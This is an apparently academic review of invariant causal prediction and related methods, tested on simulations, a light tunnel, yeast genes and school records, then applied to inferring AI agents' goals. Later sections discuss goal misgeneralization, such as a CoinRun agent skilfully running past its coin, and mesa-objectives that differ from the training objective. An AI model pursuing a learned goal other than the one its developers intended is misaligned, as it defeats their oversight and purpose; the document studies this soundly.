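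The method looks for causes by running one search per predictor. For X3, for example, it searches for the most stable set that leaves X3 out. If even that set is clearly unstable, the method concludes that X3 is a cause. Li and Goeman's p-values for single variables rest on the same reasoning. With p predictors, the method needs p searches instead of 2ᵖ tests, though each search is a hard problem. It sets its thresholds by simulation and divides α by p. Unlike ICP's error control, its error control holds only as the sample sizes grow while p stays fixed.

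Comparing the coefficients directly also detects some changes that Method II, the faster test in the original paper, misses. Suppose that Y = X1 + εY and X2 = X1 + U, where εY has variance 1. The variances of X1 and U are 1 and 4 in the first environment and 4 and 1 in the second. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X2} is far from invariant. But Method II fits a single line to the pooled data. Its slope is 0.5, and the residuals around it have variance 2.25 in both environments. {X2} therefore passes however much data there is, and since {X1} passes too, ICP reports no causal predictors. Method I would detect the difference, because it fits a line in one environment and checks its predictions in the other.

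In simulations with ten predictors and 500 observations per environment, the new method and ICP both kept the rate of false causes below the 5% target. The new method found more of the true causes in about the same time. A second comparison, of methods for recovering the whole set of causes, is harder to interpret because ICP was run on only the ten predictors left after screening. With 30 or more predictors, the target variable had at least twelve true causes, so ICP could not have found them all.

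That second comparison also used a faster approximate search, which adds or removes one predictor at a time until the score stops improving. In the tests for single causes, such a search may miss the most stable set without X3. The lowest score it finds will then be too high, and X3 may look like a cause when it isn't. The exact search avoids this error, but its running time increases steeply with the number of predictors.

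## Real data: yeast genes, a light tunnel and school records

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations and so knows the true causes. With real data, someone has to establish them independently. This is easiest for a machine whose builders know what affects what, and harder for yeast, where biologists can at least delete a gene and see how the others respond. For school records, national birth rates and exchange rates, nobody can run a comparable experiment, so how far to trust the results depends on how plausible ICP's assumptions are.

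### A machine with known causes

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two computer-controlled devices they built to test statistical methods. One is a light tunnel. A lamp at one end has separate settings for red, green and blue, and its light passes through two polarizers, which are filters on rotating frames. The angle between the polarizers determines how much light gets through. Sensors before, between and after them measure infrared and visible light, and small LEDs beside the sensors add a little more light. The tunnel records 41 numerical and categorical variables, and the experimenter can set 32 of them.

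Gamella and colleagues derived the tunnel's causal graph from background knowledge and experiments, then checked it with further randomised experiments. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first changes later measurements of the second. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because the experiments may have failed to detect a small effect.

Most of ICP's causal assumptions hold by construction in this tunnel. In the standard configuration, a script fixes the lamp, polarizer and sensor settings in advance, so the readings can't influence them. If the script chooses the settings at random, no hidden variable can affect both a setting and a reading. The experimenter also knows which environment each observation came from and whether that environment changed the target sensor.

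The second device, a wind tunnel, shows how easily these conditions can fail. In one configuration, a controller adjusts the fans to hold the air pressure constant. If pressure is the target, this creates the same kind of feedback loop as when the cook turns down the gas because the flame is too high. The weather also affects all the barometers, so it is a hidden common cause of their readings.

Even if the tunnel is well built, the statistical test can still be invalid. The intensity of the light that gets through the polarizers is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them (Malus's law), so a test that assumes linear relationships may reject the true causes.

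Gamella and colleagues used the tunnel to check ICP's premise that predictions from causes stay accurate when conditions change. They predicted the first infrared sensor's reading from various sets of variables, then intervened on the lamp, the polarizers and the sensor settings. The model that used only the three lamp colours was the most stable. Models with added non-causal variables did better in the training conditions but worse when an intervention affected those variables. A model with no predictors, which always predicted the training average, also had a constant error unless the lamp changed.

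### Why ICP found nothing in the tunnel

The stability of the empty model explains a result that could be mistaken for a failure of ICP. Gu and colleagues compared their own method, which looks for the largest invariant set, with nonlinear ICP on the light tunnel data. Nonlinear ICP uses a flexible regression instead of a linear one and typically checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.

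The target was the infrared reading behind both polarizers. The eleven predictors were the three lamp colours, the two polarizer angles, the current drawn by the lamp and five other light readings. Only the colours and angles cause the target. One environment had no interventions, while the second mixed data from experiments that each weakly disturbed one of the five other light readings. Each of 100 trials used 1,000 observations per environment.

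Nonlinear ICP selected no variables. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the method being conservative and needing stronger differences between environments. But according to the causal graph, even unlimited data would not have helped, because the interventions changed only the other sensors' readings, none of which affects the target. The target therefore had the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set was invariant. Since none of the five causes affects another, ICP could have found them all only if all five had differed across environments.

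Gu and colleagues' method, which searches for the largest invariant set, used neural networks to recover the five causes from the same environments. The variable most likely to be mistaken for a cause was the visible-light reading at the target's own position. Two LEDs that were not among the predictors shine on both sensors there, so the visible reading helps predict the infrared reading without causing it. The second environment disturbed the visible reading, which allowed the method to exclude it.

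Gu and colleagues tested the predictions under stronger interventions. A neural network that used only the five true causes explained about 91% of the target's variation whichever reading they disturbed. The figure for a network trained on all eleven predictors dropped by about 20 percentage points when they disturbed the misleading visible reading. The linear version of their method missed both polarizer angles, as Malus's law would suggest.

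ICP can also fail to identify any causes when the environments are informative but the data are limited. Gu and colleagues simulated 15 predictors and intervened on all of them in the second environment. With up to 1,000 observations, ICP estimated the coefficients less accurately than ordinary regression did, because it often identified no causes and so set the coefficients to zero.

### Other methods in the same tunnel

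Polinelli, Vinciotti and Wit (2024), in *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance*, looked for causes using a single environment, which ICP cannot do. Their target was whether the second infrared sensor read above 2,000. For each of the 512 subsets of nine predictors, they fitted a logistic regression to 10,000 observations and tested whether the squared residuals, divided by the variance the model predicted, averaged 1. From the subsets that passed, they chose the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity.

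The method selected red, green and the visible-light readings of all three sensors. Red and green are true causes, but the visible-light readings are not, and the method missed blue, which is. Polinelli and colleagues had warned that their regression might be too simple to capture the true relationship.

This test also has a more basic problem when the target is a yes-or-no variable. If a model gives the correct probability p of a "yes" for each combination of its predictors, the outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the scaled squared residuals average exactly 1, whether the predictors are causes or effects. The test can detect a regression with the wrong shape, but it can't distinguish a correct causal model from a correct non-causal one. It is more useful when the target is a count with a Poisson distribution, because leaving out a cause usually makes the counts more variable than a Poisson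 model allows.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) used the tunnel to study prediction in a new environment. They trained models on three environments and used a few observations from a fourth to choose between them. They included ICP's intersection in their comparison, but their own procedure keeps every set that passes the invariance test as a candidate.

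They don't rely on the intersection because an incomplete set of true causes can predict poorly, as one of their examples shows. In it, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, all three terms have variance 1, and the training environments shift only X1. ICP correctly selects X1 but leaves out X2. If the mean of X2 then shifts by t in a new environment, predictions from X1 alone have a mean squared error of 2 + t², compared with 1 for predictions from both causes.

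Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, studied a case that ICP rules out, in which the environments change the target's own mechanism. Their method uses an effect of the target that responds to it in the same way everywhere. Suppose a sensor averages 10 when the target is "yes" and 4 when it is "no". If the sensor averages 7 in a new environment, then half of the cases there must be "yes", even if nobody has observed the target. The full method makes this calculation separately for different values of other predictors. In the tunnel, it predicted better than the invariance-based methods they compared it with. But it is a method for prediction, and it deliberately uses an effect of the target.

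### Yeast genes and held-out deletions

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other.

The deletions could also be used to check ICP's results. If ICP identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, researchers can check whether B's activity changes in a strain without A. This test is fair only if ICP has not used that strain. Peters and colleagues therefore divided the deletion strains into three groups and looked for a deleted gene's effects using only the two groups that did not include its strain. This required about 18,500 runs of ICP, compared with about nine million if they had held out one strain at a time. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene itself.

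They counted a pair as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of pairs met this standard, so random guessing would succeed at the same rate. But the standard relies on a single measurement per strain, so about 2% of unrelated pairs would pass by chance and many weak effects would fail. It also counts indirect effects, which run through other genes, although ICP is meant to find direct causes.

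With an error level of 1% after correcting for the number of deleted genes, ICP found eight pairs that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were correct. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. The researchers also took the eight strongest pairs from each of four other methods, including simple correlation, and no method had more than two correct.

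This is good evidence that ICP found real effects, but it does not confirm the guarantee. If all the assumptions had held, the chance of even one false cause among the reported pairs would have been at most 1%, yet two of the eight failed the check. The check may have been wrong about those two, but Peters and colleagues thought the data probably violated ICP's assumptions, either because some relationships were not linear or because hidden variables strongly affected both genes in a pair. They also noted that a deletion might have changed other parts of the gene network.

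Screening may have added to the problem, because ICP tested only ten candidate causes for each target. If a deleted gene directly regulates the target but is not among the ten, its deletion changes the target in a way that the tested sets may not explain. With nearly a thousand deletion strains in the environment, one such strain might be too few for the test to detect.

### Stricter and looser standards of fit

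To guard against false assumptions, Peters and colleagues discarded a target unless at least one set of predictors fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. They also tried a cutoff of 0.01, which let in models that fitted less well. They compared Method II, the faster test, with Method I, the exact test, which they ran on 1,000 sampled observations to save time. For screening, they tried the Lasso and boosting, a technique that builds a prediction in many small steps. The table shows how many of the reported pairs were correct.

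| Test and screening method | Cutoff 0.1 | Cutoff 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Method II, boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Method II, Lasso | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Method I, boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Method I, Lasso | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

For Method II with boosting, the looser cutoff reduced the success rate from 75% to 43%. Since only the cutoff changed, the 21 pairs found with the looser cutoff should include the original eight. In that case, only 3 of the 13 additional pairs (23%) were correct. One would expect this if an assumption had often failed in the poorly fitting models. When an assumption fails, the true causes may fail the test while a set containing the wrong gene narrowly passes.

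Method I did not show the same decline, but it reported so few pairs that the comparison means little. Every version in the table did much better than the 9.2% expected from guessing.

### Human cells

ICP did less well on a later data set. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes in part of an experiment on human cells and chose one at random as the target. Their environments were the undisturbed cells and three randomly chosen interventions. ICP rejected every possible set of predictors, so it identified no causes.

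Kostin and colleagues attribute the rejections to the many unmeasured variables that affect these genes. That is plausible, but the rejections could also occur if the relationships were nonlinear or if one of the interventions affected the target through a gene outside the ten. An analyst could tell from the rejections that something was wrong, but not what to fix.

The two gene studies also used ICP differently. In yeast, Peters and colleagues searched thousands of targets and kept only the few for which some model fitted well. Kostin and colleagues had one target and nine predictors, so they couldn't look for an easier case. The yeast result shows that ICP can find some real causes in a large collection of genes, but not that it will work for a gene chosen in advance.

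In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) treat the human-cell data as a prediction problem and use the light tunnel to study causal estimation. Their method adds a penalty to ordinary regression on two environments, based on how the variables' variances and covariances differ between the environments. A larger penalty protects the predictions against larger changes of the kind already seen in training. This protection does not require a causal model, but the coefficients can be read as causal effects only under further conditions, including that the target's average value given its causes is the same in both environments. These conditions are much easier to defend for the tunnel than for a cell with thousands of interacting genes.

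### School records split by distance

Peters and colleagues used ICP to look for the causes of earning a bachelor's degree in American school records, where no experiment can check the results. The data describe 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 high schools, split by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college.

The recorded attributes gave 8,192 possible sets of predictors, of which 1,565 passed the invariance test. The empty set failed because the share of pupils who earned degrees differed between the two groups. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero, so both must appear in all 1,565 accepted sets. Higher test scores made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

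These are plausible causes, but the analysis makes the doubtful assumption that distance has no direct effect on earning a degree. A pupil who lives near a college can save money by staying at home, and may know more people who went there. Two pupils with the same test scores and family income could therefore have different chances of earning a degree because one lives closer. Economists have used distance from a college to study the effects of education because they expect it to influence how much education people get.

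If distance has a direct effect, every set should fail the invariance test given enough data. The 1,565 accepted sets are therefore some evidence against a large direct effect, but the test could easily miss a small one. With roughly 2,400 pupils in each group, chance commonly produces differences of about one percentage point in the share who earn degrees, and the test would usually miss a direct effect of two percentage points.

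Hidden confounders are another concern. Parents' ambitions for their children could affect both test scores and degrees, and these ambitions may differ between families who live near colleges and families who don't.

### Birth rates and exchange rates

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* applies ICP to national fertility rates, using continents as the environments. The results support the established view that child mortality is an important cause of fertility. Parents may have more children when they expect some to die young.

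A country's fertility rate can't change which continent it is on, so splitting the data by continent does not depend on an effect of the target. But continent could still affect fertility in ways the predictors miss. Marriage customs, religion and access to contraception vary by region, and they can affect family size even in countries with the same income and child mortality. Neighbouring countries also influence each other, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The conclusion about child mortality is credible partly because other research supports it, and ICP alone would be a weak basis for it.

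*Invariant causal prediction for sequential data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2019) extends ICP to data with a natural order, so the user does not have to define the environments in advance. The method looks for predictors whose relation to the target stays the same over time. The paper applies it to monetary policy, with the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc as the target.

An exchange rate can't affect the date, but how a country manages its currency can change over time. From September 2011 to January 2015, the Swiss National Bank refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and was prepared to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to prevent it. This changed the target's mechanism, because news that would once have pushed the euro below that level no longer did. It also created feedback, since the bank's purchases depended on the exchange rate.

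An analyst who knows about the policy can leave those years out. Without that knowledge, the analyst would have to rely on the invariance test to detect the change, and a few years of monthly figures may not be enough data for the test to do so.

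## Concepts: what would be measured if the target were a goal

ICP needs a value of the target for every observation. The yeast data included each gene's activity in each strain, and the school records showed whether each pupil earned a degree. Nobody has comparable data on goals, so a researcher who wants to run ICP on an agent must first decide what to use as the target. It could be the agent's action, the outcome the agent brings about, or the goal itself, defined as a hidden reward function or an internal state.

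No published work appears to check ICP's assumptions against each of these choices. The analysis here is original except where a source is cited.

### If the target is the action

Suppose researchers train a robot to carry parcels to a loading bay and then watch it in two warehouses. The target is the direction the robot turns, which a neural network with fixed weights chooses from a camera image. The same image always leads to the same turn, or to the same probabilities if the network chooses partly at random. Given the network's full input, including any memory the robot keeps, the turn therefore has the same distribution in both warehouses.

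ICP normally has to assume this kind of invariance, but here it holds by construction as long as nobody retrains the network. Hidden confounders are not a problem either, because anything that affects the choice has to do so through the input. A turn also can't affect the image that came before it. However, each turn changes the next image, so the steps of a single run are not independent observations. Sorting the runs by whether the parcel arrived would also be a problem, because it would define the environments by an effect of the target.

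But the researchers would learn little about the robot's goal from the result. At best, ICP would identify which parts of the input the robot responds to. A robot that heads for the bay and one that avoids it both respond to the bay's position. Both also respond to walls, which matter for almost any goal that involves moving around. The researchers can find out what the robot responds to without ICP, by editing only one part of an image and checking whether the network chooses a different turn.

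Two camera images rarely match, so the researchers would record coarser features, such as which side the bay is on. Suppose the network turns towards a blue sign, which hangs on the same side as the bay in 95% of runs in the first warehouse and 60% in the second. The robot then turns towards the bay at those same rates, so the invariance test rejects the bay's side, although the network has not changed. If the layout of the building determines where both the bay and the sign go, the sign is a hidden confounder.

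If the sign had matched the bay in 95% of runs in both warehouses, the bay's side could have passed the test. ICP might then have returned the bay's side as a direct cause of the robot's turns, and the researchers might have concluded that the robot was looking for the bay.

### If the target is the outcome

An outcome, such as whether the parcel reaches the bay, is closer to what people usually mean by a goal. But the mechanism that produces an outcome includes the agent's skill and how the world responds to the agent's actions.

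*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese in 70% of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

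Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side, whichever it chooses. It then gets the cheese in 50% of trials. Its goal is the same, but the mechanism that produces the outcome has changed, and ICP can't distinguish this change from an intervention on the target. A mouse that had lost interest in cheese and chose at random on the original ice would also succeed in 50% of trials. Recording how slippery the ice is could restore invariance, but ICP would then correctly identify the ice as a cause of success, which is a fact about the floor rather than the mouse's goal.

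Very skilled agents cause the opposite problem. Take a heating system that keeps a room at 20 degrees:

- Indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + heating + noise
- Heating = 20 − outdoor temperature + noise

Substituting the second equation into the first gives an indoor temperature of 20 plus noise in both summer and winter. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP reports no causes. The direct effect of the outdoor temperature and its effect through the heating cancel, which violates faithfulness. A controller produces this cancellation by design. An agent that reaches its goal whatever the conditions produces it too, so ICP can find less the more reliably the agent succeeds.

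The system's goal appears in these equations as the number 20, a constant inside a mechanism. ICP selects causes from among the variables, so it cannot identify the goal as a cause.

To tell whether an agent has lost skill or has a different goal, a researcher has to look at how it behaves as well as what it achieves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an agent that earns little reward in a new setting still acts as if it were pursuing something. One agent in the paper, trained on the video game CoinRun, skilfully runs past the coin it was supposed to collect.

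### If the target is hidden

The remaining option is to treat the goal itself as the target. If the goal is a reward function, which scores states or actions, nobody observes it. If it is also fixed, it has the same value in every observation. ICP compares the target's distribution across environments, and an unobserved goal provides no samples to compare.

A researcher can try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour by assuming that the agent chooses whatever scores best given what it knows, then checking whether one reward function explains the behaviour in every environment. This tests the reward function and the assumed model of planning together. If a mouse that always went right starts going left, it may have stopped wanting the cheese, or it may have learned that the cheese has moved.

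*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) makes the reverse inference. One of its algorithms takes the agent's utility function as known, observes the best decision under different mixtures of two interventions, and uses the proportion at which the decision switches to learn about how the world works. A researcher can therefore learn about either the goal or the world from a change in behaviour, but only if they already know enough about the other.

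An internal state is easier to sample, at least in a neural network. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the network's internal activity, and record its output for every observation. But the probe then becomes part of the mechanism that produces the target. Suppose an internal state shows when the robot is heading for the bay, and depends on the input in the same way in both warehouses. If the probe reads it correctly 90% of the time in one warehouse and 70% in the other, the true causes will fail the invariance test. The same data could also arise if the probe were reliable but the state depended on the input differently in each warehouse. Conversely, a probe can give stable readings while the state it measures changes, like the meter that technicians recalibrated in each setting.

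So the researchers would first have to show that the probe works equally well in every environment, which requires cases where they already know the agent's state.

Researchers could also change the question and treat each trained agent as one observation. If they trained 500 robots, the predictors could be features of the training, such as how often the sign matched the bay, and the environments could be different network designs. They could then use ICP to look for what causes agents to acquire a particular goal. Many of ICP's assumptions would be easier to meet, because the researchers control the training and can run it independently each time. But they would still need a way to measure each robot's goal.

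### Actions that change because the goal does not

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different consequences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) later adopted the same definition. Under this definition, an agent with a fixed goal should change its policy when the consequences of its actions change.

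The table illustrates this with the best choices for three imaginary mice that know how the ice behaves and where the cheese usually is. The ice carries the mouse in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 if it is "normal" and 0.25 if it is "reversed". Kenton and colleagues work out the choices of the mouse that wants cheese, and the other two columns are added here for comparison.

| Ice | Cheese is usually | Wants cheese | Wants to be on the right | Always chooses right |
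|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Normal | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Reversed | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Reversed | Left | Right | Left | Right |

All three mice behave the same way in the first row, so nobody could tell them apart from that row alone. Across all four rows, only the mouse that always chooses right has an invariant action. If the target were the action and the researcher had not recorded the ice or the cheese, the two mice with goals would look as though someone had intervened on the target.

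The pattern also depends on what the mouse believes. A mouse that wanted to avoid the cheese, and was wrong about which kind of ice it was on, would make the same choices in all four rows as the mouse that wants cheese.

Kenton and colleagues use their definition to discover agents by experiment. They add a variable to the causal graph for each mechanism, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's rule for choosing. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and records whether the mouse's rule changes.

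To find out what the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter next makes the cheese turn up at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Its response to the cheese's location doesn't depend on any further effect of the cheese, so the method labels getting the cheese as the mouse's utility. As a check, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its movement. If the choice was a decision made for its consequences, it should no longer respond to changes in the cheese's location.

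This method provably recovers the correct graph under several assumptions, including that the agent makes the best choice in every experiment and that the experimenter can give any mechanism any form. These are strong requirements for a real animal or a large neural network. The method also assumes that the agent values the same variables throughout, so it does not test whether the goal is stable.

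The action rule can change only if the agent can find out about the new conditions. If someone reverses the ice for a single trial without warning, the mouse will choose as before. According to Kenton and colleagues, most trained networks are similar because their weights no longer change. By their definition, such a network is generally not an agent by itself, although the training process that produced it is. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adapt to a heater that cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently for such a heater.

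If a network's input describes a change, the network can adapt to it without new weights. Its action given the full input is still invariant. But if the researcher's features leave out that description, the network's rule will seem to differ between environments.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that an agent's decision rule violates the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others. They infer that methods based on this principle apply only where no agents help generate the data. ICP assumes less, because only the target's mechanism has to stay the same. It could still be used to study how farmers' decisions affect a harvest, if those decisions were among the predictors. The difficulty arises when the decision is the target or an unrecorded part of the target's mechanism. Lucas raised a similar objection to the large economic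 models.

### Three views of what a goal is

Whether a goal can be invariant also depends on what a goal is. On one view, it is something stored inside the agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces a network of this kind, the paper calls the network's objective the mesa-objective, which can differ from the objective used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to reach red things.

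This view fits ICP's idea of a fixed mechanism best. Once training ends, the mesa-objective depends only on the network's internal workings, so moving the agent to a new maze does not by itself change it. Hubinger and colleagues expect such an agent to pursue the mesa-objective more reliably than the training objective in new conditions. A maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish the two objectives.

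But they also hold that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. For any system, we can write an objective that gives a score of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. This objective fits the system's behaviour in every environment, so it is perfectly invariant but uninformative. A test for a stable goal must therefore also require the goal to predict behaviour the researcher has not yet seen.

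The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare describing a system as a "device", which responds to its inputs by fixed rules, with describing it as an "agent", which pursues a goal, perhaps with mistakes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's observed behaviour.

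One test compared the device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving through a small grid with four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was much more probable. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent description was still about 100,000 times as probable as the device description. A goal can therefore be detected even when it is pursued poorly, if the agent description allows for mistakes.

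In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues scored each description of the triangle by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves, so lower scores are better. Describing the triangle as a device scored 64.5, as an agent with a single goal 92.1, and as an agent that could switch goals 30.3. An observer who considered only fixed goals would have decided that the triangle was not an agent. On this view, a goal is invariant if one description of it predicts behaviour well in every environment, so whether a goal counts as invariant depends on which descriptions the observer allows.

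Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on actual behaviour can mistake a lucky object for an agent. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The objection is weaker when the observer has seen many environments, because some of them may contain wider pipes.

The definitions can conflict when applied to the same system. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, normally combines a policy network with search. Orseau and colleagues consider the network without the search, and find it much simpler to describe it as trying to win than to list its weights. For Hubinger and colleagues, the network would have an objective only if it ran a search internally. For Kenton and colleagues, a network with frozen weights would generally count as an agent only together with its training.

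Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes values as a collection of motives that past rewards have shaped and that different contexts activate. A person may be competitive at work and generous at home without having one goal that explains both. If the theory is right, a test for a single goal should fail whenever the environments activate different motives, even though nothing inside the agent has changed. The rule that links contexts to motives could still be invariant. To test it, researchers would have to record the features that activate each motive. But if they recorded the agent's full input, they would be testing how its action depends on that input, which is invariant by construction.

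The switching agent of Orseau and colleagues is similar, but its switches depend on time, not context. Its chance of switching at step t is 1/(t + 1), wherever the triangle is.

### Learning the variables

ICP takes its variables as given. The robot's camera supplies only pixels, so somebody has to decide that "the side the bay is on" is a variable. This choice can determine which goal a researcher finds. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model leaves out what an agent values but includes the causes of that thing, their method will label those causes as valuable. For example, if the model left out the cheese, the mouse would seem to want to be in a particular position.

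*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) draws on the philosophy of physics to describe two approaches to this problem. One is to decide which changes should make no difference, and the other is to look for the variables in terms of which a law stays the same. The commuter's destination stays the same even though their means of transport changes with the weather.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to learn such variables from the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with the example of classifying pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so an ordinary network can classify the pictures by their background and then fail on a cow at the beach. ICP is awkward to apply here because it assumes meaningful causal relations among the observed variables, which in this case are pixels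 that do not cause one another.

IRM instead looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns an image into features, and a prediction rule w that uses those features. It minimises the total prediction error, Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), while requiring the same w to be the best possible rule in every environment e. If grass goes with cows in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another, the best rule using grass differs between them, so Φ should leave grass out.

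This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ makes the prediction itself and w is a number that multiplies it. The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions in that environment slightly up or down would not reduce the error. The user chooses λ, the weight on invariance.

With squared error, IRM requires only that the target's average given the features be the same in every environment, so the noise may vary. That would help with an agent that is clumsier in some settings but still right on average. However, IRM has no equivalent of ICP's bound on false causes, and it needs a label for every example. It could learn which features of the camera image predict the robot's turns in both warehouses, but the target would still be those turns rather than the robot's goal.

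Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to classify each digit as low or high. The digit agreed with the label 75% of the time, while the colour agreed 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A network trained the ordinary way was 87% accurate in training and 17% accurate in the test. With IRM, accuracy was 71% in training and 67% in the test, close to the 73% test accuracy of a network given only grey images.

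They also proved a guarantee for linear problems with enough sufficiently varied environments, but could not extend it to nonlinear ones. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than features whose relation to the label varies. With fewer environments, it relies on some of those unstable features. In the nonlinear case, a predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective and match the right predictor in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one when conditions differ enough. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy can fall almost to zero.

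*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with two yes-or-no features on which the practical version of IRM fails. The first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. Exact IRM uses only the first feature and has a test error of 0.18. Ordinary training has a test error of 0.28, and the idealised form of the practical method has a test error of 0.38.

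The reason is that the practical method checks only one number per environment. With the label coded as +1 or −1, the faulty predictor outputs 0.96 when both features are +1, while the true average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When only the first feature is +1, it outputs 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors balance in both environments, so rescaling the predictions would not help. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments need not fix this.

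IRM has done better when researchers built the environments to expose a particular shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three mechanisms to insert or select misleading cues in three collections of texts. They made the cue stronger in one training environment than in the other. When they reversed the cue in the test, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of mechanism and collection, by 7 to 58 percentage points. It lost 2 to 12 points when the cue still worked. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the results don't show what would happen if the whole network were trained.

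The gains are usually smaller when the environments were not designed for the purpose. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of language inference in which IRM improved little on ordinary training, and attributes this partly to the sample size and to how common and strong the misleading correlations are. More varied environments help, but they may help other methods too. In one set of coloured-digit experiments in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), greater diversity raised accuracy on the worst group from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ordinary training.

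Grunenwald and colleagues knew which cue to vary because they had put it there. But the researchers watching the robot would have to suspect that the blue sign mattered before they thought of moving it.

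## Theory: inferring a reward function from behaviour in several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, given an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Some IRL results describe what can be inferred from behaviour in several environments, and these are the nearest counterpart to ICP for goals.

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could work out what a controller was minimising by watching it act. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) cite both Kalman and Lucas's criticism of economic models, and conclude that predicting how people will act under a new policy may require knowing their rewards.

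### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose a mouse lives in two squares, left and right. At each step it either stays or switches, and it values a pellet on the next step half as much as a pellet now. It loses one pellet when it switches to the right, gains one for each step it stays there, and gains two when it switches back. If it goes right and comes straight back, it loses one pellet and gains two a step later, which it values the same as the one it lost. The gains and losses also cancel on longer visits. The mouse has no reason to prefer either action, so it behaves like a mouse that never receives pellets.

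Anyone can construct such a disguise for any agent. Let s be the current state, s′ the next one and γ the discount factor, which is ½ for the mouse. Choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. The discounted additions over a run are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on.

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Adding such terms to the reward is called potential shaping, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The mouse's pellets are an example, with Φ equal to 0 on the left and −2 on the right.

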